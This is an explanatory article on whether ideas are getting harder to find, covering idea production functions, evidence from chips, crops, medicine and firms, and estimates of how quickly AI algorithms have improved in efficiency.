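# Ideas Getting Harder to Find and the Research Effort Behind Algorithmic Progress in AI

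## What does it mean for ideas to get harder to find?

"Ideas are getting harder to find" is a claim from the economics of growth. It means that a technology keeps improving at a steady percentage rate only while the research effort behind it keeps growing, because each percentage gain takes more work than the last. Economists have tested the claim on computer chips, crops and medicine, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI) algorithms, the methods developers use to turn data and computing power into a working model. These algorithms have improved quickly, but the number of people working on them has also grown quickly, which raises the question of how fast they would improve if that number levelled off.

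Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. That averages about 2.5-fold a year. Progress this fast needs to be charted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Anything that grows by the same percentage every year appears on such a chart as a straight line.

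Two different histories could produce a line like that. A team of fixed size may have made the same percentage gain every year, or each gain may have been harder than the last, with an ever larger team making up the difference. The line alone doesn't show which happened, but the difference matters when extending it, because in the second case progress would slow once the team stopped growing.

### The basic quantities

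Algorithmic efficiency (A) is how much AI performance developers get from a given amount of computation. If new methods cut the number of chips needed to train a model to a given standard in a month from 1,000 to 250, A has risen fourfold. Growth in A is algorithmic progress. Effective compute is A multiplied by the physical computation, so a developer with ten times the chips and algorithms four times as efficient has forty times the effective compute. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes growth in effective compute as a key driver of today's capable systems.

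Research effort (S) is the quantity of research input. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) mostly measures it by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, rather than by counting researchers. If such a worker earns $250,000 a year, a laboratory that spends $500 million a year has a research effort of 2,000, even if it employs 800 people and spends the rest of the money on machines. Dividing by the wage prevents a general pay rise from counting as extra research. It also gives less weight to less able recruits, because they earn less.

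Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology's level, A, divided by research effort. Suppose 100 researchers raise A by 20 percent a year, or 0.2 percentage points each. If a decade later it takes 400 researchers to get the same 20 percent, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of what it was, even though A plotted on a log scale is as straight a line as before.

### Two models of research

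An idea production function is an equation that links research effort, and sometimes the existing level of technology, to the rate of progress. Paul Romer's growth theory of 1990 and that of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt of 1992 use a very simple one:

growth rate of A = α · S

The constant α is research productivity. If a hundred researchers produce 20 percent growth this year, they will produce 20 percent growth every year after that, so exponential growth doesn't require adding researchers. Doubling the staff to two hundred would permanently raise growth to 40 percent a year.

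That last implication is where the model ran into trouble. Charles Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that it contradicts the record of the industrialised economies, where research staffs had multiplied and growth rates had not. Jones's amended equation brings in the level of technology already reached:

dA/dt = δ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the amount by which A rises per unit of time, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g_A:

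g_A = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The difficulty parameter, β, measures how much harder proportional gains become as the technology advances. With β = 1, every doubling of A halves the percentage gain that a given staff can make in a year. With β = 0.2, a doubling reduces it by only about 13 percent. With β = 0, the level of technology has no effect on the percentage gain, and if λ is also 1, the equation reduces to Romer's, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production*. If β were negative, discoveries would make the next proportional gain easier, and progress would speed up even with a fixed staff. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

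One reason to expect β to be positive is that people find the easiest ideas first. The writer Holden Karnofsky, in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, considers this part of the nature of discovery. On this view, falling output per researcher is not a sign that scientific culture has decayed, and adding people who look for ideas would do more to restore the pace of discovery than repairing the culture would.

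The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much the rate of progress rises when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because many of them run the same experiments or pursue the same result. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies Jones's equation to AI companies, treats λ as a penalty for working in parallel and caps it at 1.

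Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 for their main results and check them again at 0.75. One reason they give is that dividing spending by wages already adjusts for lower average talent among researchers. Another is that crowding should be worse when a field doubles in a single year than when it doubles gradually. The second reason does not apply well to AI, where total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A λ below 1 seems the safer assumption for AI, though how far below is unknown.

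### What steady growth requires

Suppose A grows at a constant rate. The left side of Jones's growth equation then never changes, so the right side cannot change either, and S^λ · A^(−β) has to stay constant. Taking logarithms:

λ · log S − β · log A = constant

The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate. Differentiating with respect to time therefore gives λ · g_S − β · g_A = 0, where g_S is the growth rate of research effort, and hence

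g_A = (λ/β) · g_S

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When growth is steady, the technology's growth rate equals r times the growth rate of research effort, so it does not depend on the size of the research staff.

When λ and β both equal 1, r = 1 and the growth rate of A is δ · S/A. If research effort and efficiency both double every year, S/A stays constant and so does the growth rate, so efficiency keeps doubling every year for as long as effort does. With the same yearly doubling of effort, efficiency would grow by only 41 percent a year if r were 0.5 and would quadruple every year if r were 2. One can also read r as the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of *cumulative* research effort, since under steady exponential growth cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort.

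The growth rate of A tends to return to r times the growth rate of effort. If A grows faster than that, difficulty rises faster than the growing staff can offset, and progress slows. If A grows more slowly, the staff more than offsets the rising difficulty, and progress speeds up. A one-off doubling of the staff, on top of its usual growth, therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. The line on the chart ends up parallel to the old one but higher by a factor of 2^r. In Romer's model, the same doubling would make the line permanently steeper. In *Growth*, a review of such models, Jones (1998) writes that, in general, a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income, depending on the model.

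Steady trends identify only r, because they give one equation for two unknowns, λ and β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 1 and a field with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 produce the same trend line with the same staffing. Erdil and colleagues count the scale constant as a third unknown, so an analyst needs at least three periods of data, and more if the data are noisy. Effort must also have grown at different rates across those periods. A laboratory that has always expanded at the same pace provides almost no evidence on λ and β separately.

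### When the staff stops growing

In Romer's model a hiring freeze changes nothing. The same people go on delivering the same percentage.

In Jones's model with β above zero, each gain in efficiency slightly lowers its growth rate, and if research effort is constant, no new researchers offset that decline. Erdil and colleagues solve the equation exactly. With constant effort, A^β rises by the same amount each year, so at β = 1 efficiency rises by a fixed amount a year. It keeps rising indefinitely, but its percentage growth falls towards zero, and the straight line on the logarithmic chart flattens.

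The table shows efficiency after a freeze in a field where efficiency had been doubling every year. Efficiency at the time of the freeze is set to 1.

| Years after the freeze | Romer | Jones, λ = β = 1 | Jones, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 | 20 |

Both Jones columns assume the same past, in which staff and efficiency each doubled every year and r equals 1. After ten years, they differ by a factor of 2.5. (Romer's model fits a steady yearly doubling only if the staff was constant all along, so its column continues that doubling.) Even a good estimate of r therefore doesn't determine how sharply efficiency growth would slow.

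How quickly growth slows after the freeze depends on β multiplied by the growth rate at that moment. If efficiency is doubling yearly, growth halves after about 1.4 years when β is 1, and after 2.9 years when β is 0.5. National economies slow much more gradually. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, considers an economy whose productivity growth starts at 2 percent and is falling toward 1 percent. Growth takes 14 years to reach the halfway point of 1.5 percent when β is 3, and 203 years when β is 0.2. A technology that improves quickly uses up its easy gains quickly, so a shortage of new researchers would slow its progress early.

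### Harder in what sense?

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, so a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. They admit that they chose this definition for convenience, and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, found both the exponential baseline and the word "harder" odd. He was responding to an early draft in which the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had risen 25-fold since the early 1970s (the later version has 18-fold). Density had doubled about 25 times since then, to some 32 million times its starting level. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first one did, and DeLong was not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers. Measured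 by the density added, each researcher had become more than a million times as productive. DeLong added that being easy to write down is a poor reason to make exponential models the default.

Later statistical work supports DeLong on the baseline, at least for whole economies. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, studied total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. With its 1947 level set to 1, American productivity rose by about 0.025 a year for the next seven decades, so its annual growth rate fell from about 2.5% to about 1%. Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the data up to 1983 and used each to forecast 1984 to 2019. The straight line came close, while the exponential curve was far too high. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026; Callum Jones, not Charles), in *Is Growth Additive?*, formally compared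 additive (straight-line) and exponential growth using American data from 1890 to 2022. The probability of additive growth ended close to 1, even though the starting probabilities strongly favoured exponential growth.

If the natural baseline is instead a constant amount of progress each year, "harder" should mean a β above 1 in Jones's equation, because at β = 1 a fixed staff adds a fixed amount each year. Chips fail this stricter test. Jones puts their β at about 0.2, so each added unit of density has become much easier to get. The American economy passes, with a β of about 3, which means that even additions of constant size have come to need more research. That figure is open to dispute because it depends on how one counts researchers. Callum Jones and colleagues object that formal research spending captures only a fraction of innovative activity and that estimates of the exponent are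 unstable, and their own results suggest a β near 1. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore strong for percentage gains but much weaker for absolute ones.

The value of β is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how progress is measured. Chip density rises with the square of how finely a manufacturer can draw lines on silicon. Someone who tracked fineness instead of density would see half the growth rate from the same researchers, and would report a β of 0.4 and half the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues point out that for many technologies it is unclear whether A should be a measure, its logarithm or its exponential. Values of β from different fields are therefore not directly comparable, and a value of r for AI holds only for the measure of efficiency used to estimate it.

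DeLong's objection does not change the staffing requirement. For any β above zero, including the β = 1 that amounts to DeLong's own baseline, research effort must keep growing to sustain a constant exponential growth rate. The middle column of the table shows additive growth, with efficiency up about eightfold ten years after the freeze instead of a thousandfold. The forecast is the same whether that is called a slowdown or normal growth.

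## Does research get harder in other industries?

Bloom and colleagues compared long records of technological progress with the research spending behind it to test whether a fixed number of researchers keeps producing the same percentage gain. They studied the American economy as a whole, computer chips, four crops, medicine and more than a thousand companies, and found that research productivity fell almost everywhere. Critics mostly accept the calculations but dispute the cause of the decline.

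To measure research effort, the team divided research spending by a wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Without that division, research productivity would appear to fall even in Romer's model. But if less able people now go to college, graduate pay understates what a researcher of fixed ability costs, which exaggerates the growth of effort. The team got similar results when it divided by national income per person instead.

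### From the national economy to single products

For the whole economy, the measure of research effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which are mostly research and development but also include software, books, music and films. By this measure, effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year. Growth in total factor productivity ended somewhat lower than it began, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Slower growth accounts for a factor of less than 2 in that fall, and rising effort accounts for the rest.

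In the late 1990s several economists showed how national figures like these could mislead. Suppose an economy has 10 products with 10 researchers each, and every product improves by 2% a year. A generation later it has 100 products, still with 10 researchers each and still improving by 2%. The total number of researchers has risen tenfold and growth hasn't changed, even though no product has become harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues studied individual products to see whether this had happened.

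Data on single products have the opposite weakness, since every existing product might run into diminishing returns while inventors keep creating new kinds, as they did with steam, electric power and semiconductors. The national figures address this possibility. An economy that grew only by adding products would follow Romer's original model, in which a 23-fold rise in research effort should have raised growth 23-fold. The model could still fit the figures if all the extra researchers had worked on improving old products and none on inventing new kinds. Bloom and colleagues find this unlikely, because firms would then have added no researchers to the one activity whose returns had held up.

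Few products have good enough records for the test. In slides from 2018, Bloom and colleagues list candidates they considered, including solar panels, aircraft speed and the cost of sequencing a human genome, but they could not measure the research that went into any of these. The remaining cases come from established industries with long statistical series, so they may provide little evidence about young fields.

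### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by the same factor, an average of 6.8% a year. Nintil, a blog that worked through the data, notes that growth in transistor counts has slowed less than growth in the measures used in other versions of Moore's law, such as computations per dollar. Those measures would show research productivity falling even faster.

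The effort figures combine the spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers. Much of that spending had little to do with Moore's law. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, and by 2010 only 8% were. Weighting each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors gives the lowest estimate of the fall in research productivity, a factor of 8. A broader count gives 26. Counting Intel alone gives 347, and adding AMD gives 352. These two figures mostly reflect Intel's growth, since it did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

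The published 2020 version also replaces transistor counts with the chip industry's total factor productivity. On that measure, Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 from 1975 to 2011. The size of the decline is therefore quite uncertain, but it is large in every version.

### Crops, medicine and companies

For crops, progress means yield per acre on American farms, and effort means public and private research on that crop. Between 1969 and 2009, effort on better seed grew about 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold, more than effort rose, because yield growth also slowed. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, considers farming one of the easier places to measure long-run technological change, and also concludes that steady gains have taken more and more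 research.

The results here also depend heavily on which research is counted. When research on crop protection (pesticides, for example) is included, effort grew only 5-fold for corn and less than 2-fold for cotton. Research productivity in cotton then rose by 1.3% a year, the one clear exception to falling research productivity among the case studies. Declining land quality could also have hidden some of the progress in seeds. Bloom and colleagues reply that the acreage of some crops shrank, and that land quality would have had to decline implausibly fast to explain the results.

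The test in medicine avoids DeLong's objection to exponential baselines. Life expectancy rises by a fairly constant number of years per decade, so the team measured output as the years of life saved by lower death rates from a disease. They measured effort by counting either all scientific papers on the disease or only those reporting clinical trials. The number of heart disease trials grew 24-fold, while the years of life saved per trial fell by a factor of 25. For breast cancer, years saved per trial fell by a factor of 23. For all cancers together, they fell by a factor of about 5 per trial but only 1.2 per paper. Papers are a rough measure of effort because they are also an output of research. Still, most of these results mean that gains of constant absolute size have become harder to achieve, which is a stronger finding than the one for chips.

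Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder.

The company data cover more of the economy but measure ideas less precisely. The team used growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a proxy for new ideas, although all of these can change for reasons unrelated to research. Among 469 listed firms followed across three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity, measured by sales, fell 9.2-fold. Research productivity stayed roughly constant at only about 4% of those firms and improved at 12%. The main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank, but including them still gives a fall of 6- to 8-fold. In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), Boeing and Hünermund repeated the analysis with three decades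 of company data from China and Germany and also found diminishing returns.

### A steep decline with a mild difficulty

Bloom and colleagues estimate the difficulty parameter, β, by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the technology's growth rate. For chips, β is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the whole economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or above 3. The crop and company values of β below come from the 2017 working paper. Where a crop has two figures, the first counts only seed research and the second also counts crop protection research.

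| Field | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930–2015 | about −5% | above 3 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% / −6.2% | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% / −4.4% | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% / −3.3% | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% / +1.3% | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

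Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have almost the lowest β in the table, because chip density doubles much more often than the economy's productivity. Each doubling of density reduced research productivity by only about 13%, but density doubled more than 20 times in 43 years, and the losses compounded. The economy's productivity takes about 46 years to double at 1.5% a year. With the working paper's β of 3.4, a single doubling cuts research productivity by about 90%.

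With λ (the duplication parameter) set at 1, the returns to research, r, are about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. One doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip density, while the economy needed about three doublings of effort to double its productivity. A lower λ would not change this contrast. With λ at 0.75, the team found that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year, which implies a β of about 0.15 and leaves r at about 5.

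It made sense to keep adding researchers to chip development because their work produced so much progress and demand for computing grew so fast. But seed research for corn and soybeans grew by nearly 8% a year, while chip research grew by just under 7%. These figures come from Bloom and colleagues, and they don't support the paper's further claim that chip research grew faster than research in any other part of the economy.

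With research effort held constant and λ at 1, the 35% growth rate of chip density would have halved in about 15 years despite the industry's low β, while the economy's growth rate would have taken about 20 years to halve. Even then, chip density would have been growing far faster than the economy.

### Why would each researcher achieve less?

The low-hanging-fruit account that Karnofsky favours is one explanation. Another is the "burden of knowledge", which the economist Benjamin Jones proposed in 2009 (his argument is separate from those of Charles and Callum Jones). As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can make discoveries. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary of this work, inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams. Both trends would lower output per researcher even if the remaining discoveries were no harder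 in themselves. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, note that Benjamin Jones linked these trends to national growth only through a model and did not test the link in the data.

Research productivity may also fall for reasons unrelated to the nature of discovery. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be doing "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that governments may have cut back the basic research on which later work depends. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) in which average research productivity falls temporarily as more people choose research over production. If causes like these dominate, β measures institutions as much as technology, and it could change if those institutions do.

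Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find in Bloom and colleagues' sense, but argues in *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* that people also get better at finding them and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Crawford takes the long-run acceleration of growth as a sign that the improvement usually outweighs the added difficulty, and considers the slowdown of the past fifty years a historical aberration. This conflicts with Bloom and colleagues less than it appears to, because Crawford's "better" includes having more researchers, which they count as effort. Their measure of research productivity already includes the effect of better instruments and methods, so it declined despite those improvements.

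### Ideas or markets?

Fort and colleagues object more directly that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth rather than observing them, so anything else that holds growth back, such as regulation or weak competition, is counted as worse research. They instead studied the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth, by matching American patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021.

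Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose over the period. So did two measures meant to capture quality: citations by other firms, and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. A firm that doubled its research spending obtained about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 39% more by 2016. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. Only the part of growth that firms' own patents did not predict weakened, especially after 2002.

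An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses these findings to argue that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. It gives the example of a seed company that keeps breeding better varieties, but farmers don't buy them because they are wary of the risk. Yields would stagnate even though the research had worked. The essay also cites research on American firms in which each firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. It offers possible reasons, including market power and regulation, but doesn't settle on one. Fort and colleagues raise a different possibility, that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas, which would mean that part of the problem is in research after all.

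Worse markets might explain the decline in research productivity since the 1980s. Fort and colleagues' data begin in 1977, and the national research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. But it fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, and most of that drop came before the 1980s. Markets are an even harder explanation to apply to chips, because transistor density is a physical property of the product, and a good firm's failure to win customers does not reduce the density of the densest chip.

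Bloom and colleagues make a similar argument against the objection that the decline in research productivity reflects bad measurement. In the cases they study, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so productivity would have stayed constant only if the technology's true growth rate had doubled just as often. Consistently underestimating growth by one percentage point would not explain the decline. An uncounted input, such as knowledge from other fields, could explain it only if that input had grown more slowly than the effort they counted.

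The patent evidence also conflicts with Bloom and colleagues' findings less than the title of Fort and colleagues' paper suggests, because the two teams define research productivity differently. Bloom and colleagues divide *percentage growth* by effort, while Fort and colleagues divide the *number* of new patents by spending. If every patent adds the same fixed amount to knowledge, Jones's equation implies that patents per researcher rise with the stock of knowledge whenever β is below 1. A rising patent count would then rule out a β above 1 but could not distinguish a β of 0.5 from Romer's zero. If every patent instead improves technology by the same percentage, the rising count contradicts Bloom and colleagues. Neither citations nor novel wording can show which kind of improvement a patent represents. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the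 unpatented ones may matter more for growth and be getting scarcer.

There is strong evidence that steady percentage gains have usually required growing research effort. The evidence that ideas themselves are getting harder to find is weaker, and the recent slowdown in the economy as a whole may well have other causes.

### What carries over to AI

Chips improved at a steady rate while the research effort behind them grew quickly, which is a good reason to examine the inputs to AI research before extrapolating any trend.

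The dispute about markets matters less for algorithms than for national economies. Algorithmic efficiency, like transistor density, is a technical quantity, and neither sales nor market share enters into it. The dispute matters more for what AI could do for the wider economy. If Bloom and colleagues are right, a large supply of AI researchers is exactly what growth needs. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* questions that conclusion on the strength of Fort and colleagues' results. (EIG, the Economic Innovation Group, employs Goldschlag.)

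No value of β from another industry can be applied directly to AI. The estimates range from −0.9 to 7.2, and the one for cotton changes sign depending on whether pesticide research is included. Chips seem the most similar to AI algorithms, but their β of 0.2 comes from one measure of one technology. AI is also a younger field than most in the sample, and the cancer record suggests that a field's early years can be a poor guide to its later ones.

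The leading AI laboratories have also expanded faster than the chip industry, which took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. The same increase would take the laboratories between two and a half and just over four years at their 2023 to 2025 pace of hiring, so duplication of research could be much worse than it was in chips.

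## How fast are AI algorithms improving?

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers fix a level of performance, such as a test score, and track how much computation developers need to reach it as their methods improve. If one model needs 9 million chip-hours of training to reach a certain score, and a model built two years later needs 1 million, efficiency has risen ninefold, or threefold a year. Most studies count arithmetic operations instead of chip-hours, because otherwise faster chips would look like better algorithms.

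Researchers often give the rate as a doubling time. If efficiency triples every year, it grows by a factor of 3^t in t years, so it doubles when 3^t = 2. The doubling time is therefore t = ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

For several years, the standard estimate was that language model algorithms improved 3-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, while some experiments from 2026 give less than 2-fold. Much of this gap arises because the studies measure different kinds of progress.

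### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, with one forty-fourth of the computation. That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every 9 months. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about 8 months. That is an improvement of nearly threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Both halving times are highly uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives 95% confidence intervals of 4 to 25 months for the 2022 estimate and 4.5 to 14.3 months for the 2024 estimate.

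The language-model estimate came from a statistical model that treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any given date. Ho later called this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If the laboratories with the most computing power also have the best methods, the model cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

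### Taking the innovations out one by one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained a small language model with modern methods, undid the innovations of the past decade one at a time, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to perform as well. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

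The researchers also compared the modern design with an LSTM, the kind of network that language models used before Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017. Almost all current language models are based on the Transformer. At small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7. The gains partly overlap, so multiplying those from separate papers overstates progress.

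The researchers relied on published figures for innovations that were too hard to test this way. They estimated gains of about 3-fold from better datasets, about 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into units, and 2-fold from "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model runs for each piece of text. These bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

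Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared larger models. They trained each design at a range of sizes and fitted the results to a curve:

L − 1.9 = K · C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. C is the training computation and K is a constant. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the computation removes 19% of the Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's. For every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation, the ratio of the computation the LSTM needs to match it grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

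The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with training computation. But a Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's, so most of the later innovations save a roughly constant proportion of the computation at any scale.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change that matters more at larger scales, in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. An influential formula from 2020 put most of any extra computation into making the model larger. In 2022, researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The older formula wastes little computation at the small scales where it was tested, but at the scale of 2023, correcting it makes training 3.7 times as efficient.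 This estimate assumes that developers had been following the older formula, but for many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they were.

For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, the curves imply these gains since 2012:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold |
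| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year and falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data or uncounted innovations might explain the gap.

The total is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the total assumes the curves hold across at least five more orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Tadepalli quotes an earlier figure of 6,930-fold from the same study. The LSTM might also do better with more tuning. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more secure than the total, because it held throughout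 the sensitivity tests.

### Progress without new ideas

Because of scale dependence, measured efficiency can rise without any new inventions. If developers kept one Transformer design and trained larger versions of it each year, its efficiency advantage over the LSTM would keep growing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over a Transformer without mixture of experts.

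If part of the growth in A comes from larger training budgets, estimates of research productivity wrongly include gains that came from money and chips rather than from researchers. Cunningham and colleagues compare algorithmic progress to total factor productivity because analysts usually infer both from what measured inputs don't explain. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training computation grows along with them, which would limit how far AI systems could improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips.

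Small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of about 10^16 operations, algorithms became only about 20 times as efficient in a decade, while Moore's law would give a 32-fold gain.

### How much of it is data?

Better training data also lets developers reach a given performance with less computation, so it counts towards algorithmic efficiency even when the algorithm itself stays the same. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of data from that of algorithms. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved efficiency 12-fold, while updating the model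 recipe improved it 3.7-fold. Updating both improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44-fold, so here too they overlap.

These proportions may not hold for the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits more from carefully filtered text because it has little capacity to waste. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much of the work on model design, which made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory. Their datasets are mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from more careful selection are limited. They did not test synthetic data, which AI models generate, or data that companies buy from human experts.

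The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a check with the data held constant. Entrants try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach calculates from the records that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in all. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

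Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, starts from cost instead. The open-source project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing time, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from making better use of particular chips and 8-fold from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold. The 700-fold figure that Cunningham and colleagues report for GPT-2 is seven times as large, but over seven years the two figures amount to 1.9-fold and 2.5-fold a year, respectively.

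### Estimates from released models

GPT-2 is a very old target, and progress on current models is harder to measure because benchmarks soon become too easy. If every new model scores close to 100% on a test, the test doesn't show which is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by linking 38 benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Its statistical model estimates a capability for each of 179 AI models and a difficulty for each benchmark, chosen so that the differences between capability and difficulty best reproduce the known scores. This puts a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

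To get from capability to efficiency, Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k · ln C + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and k for how much capability extra computation buys. If b rises by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with less computation, by a factor of e^(Δb/k). From three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, they estimate k at 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

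The method's weak point is k, because a small change in k has a large effect on the exponential. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives an improvement of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold. The central estimate rises to 9-fold if the comparison uses the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones. The method also assumes that k is constant over time, which rules out scale-dependent improvements. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test for them.

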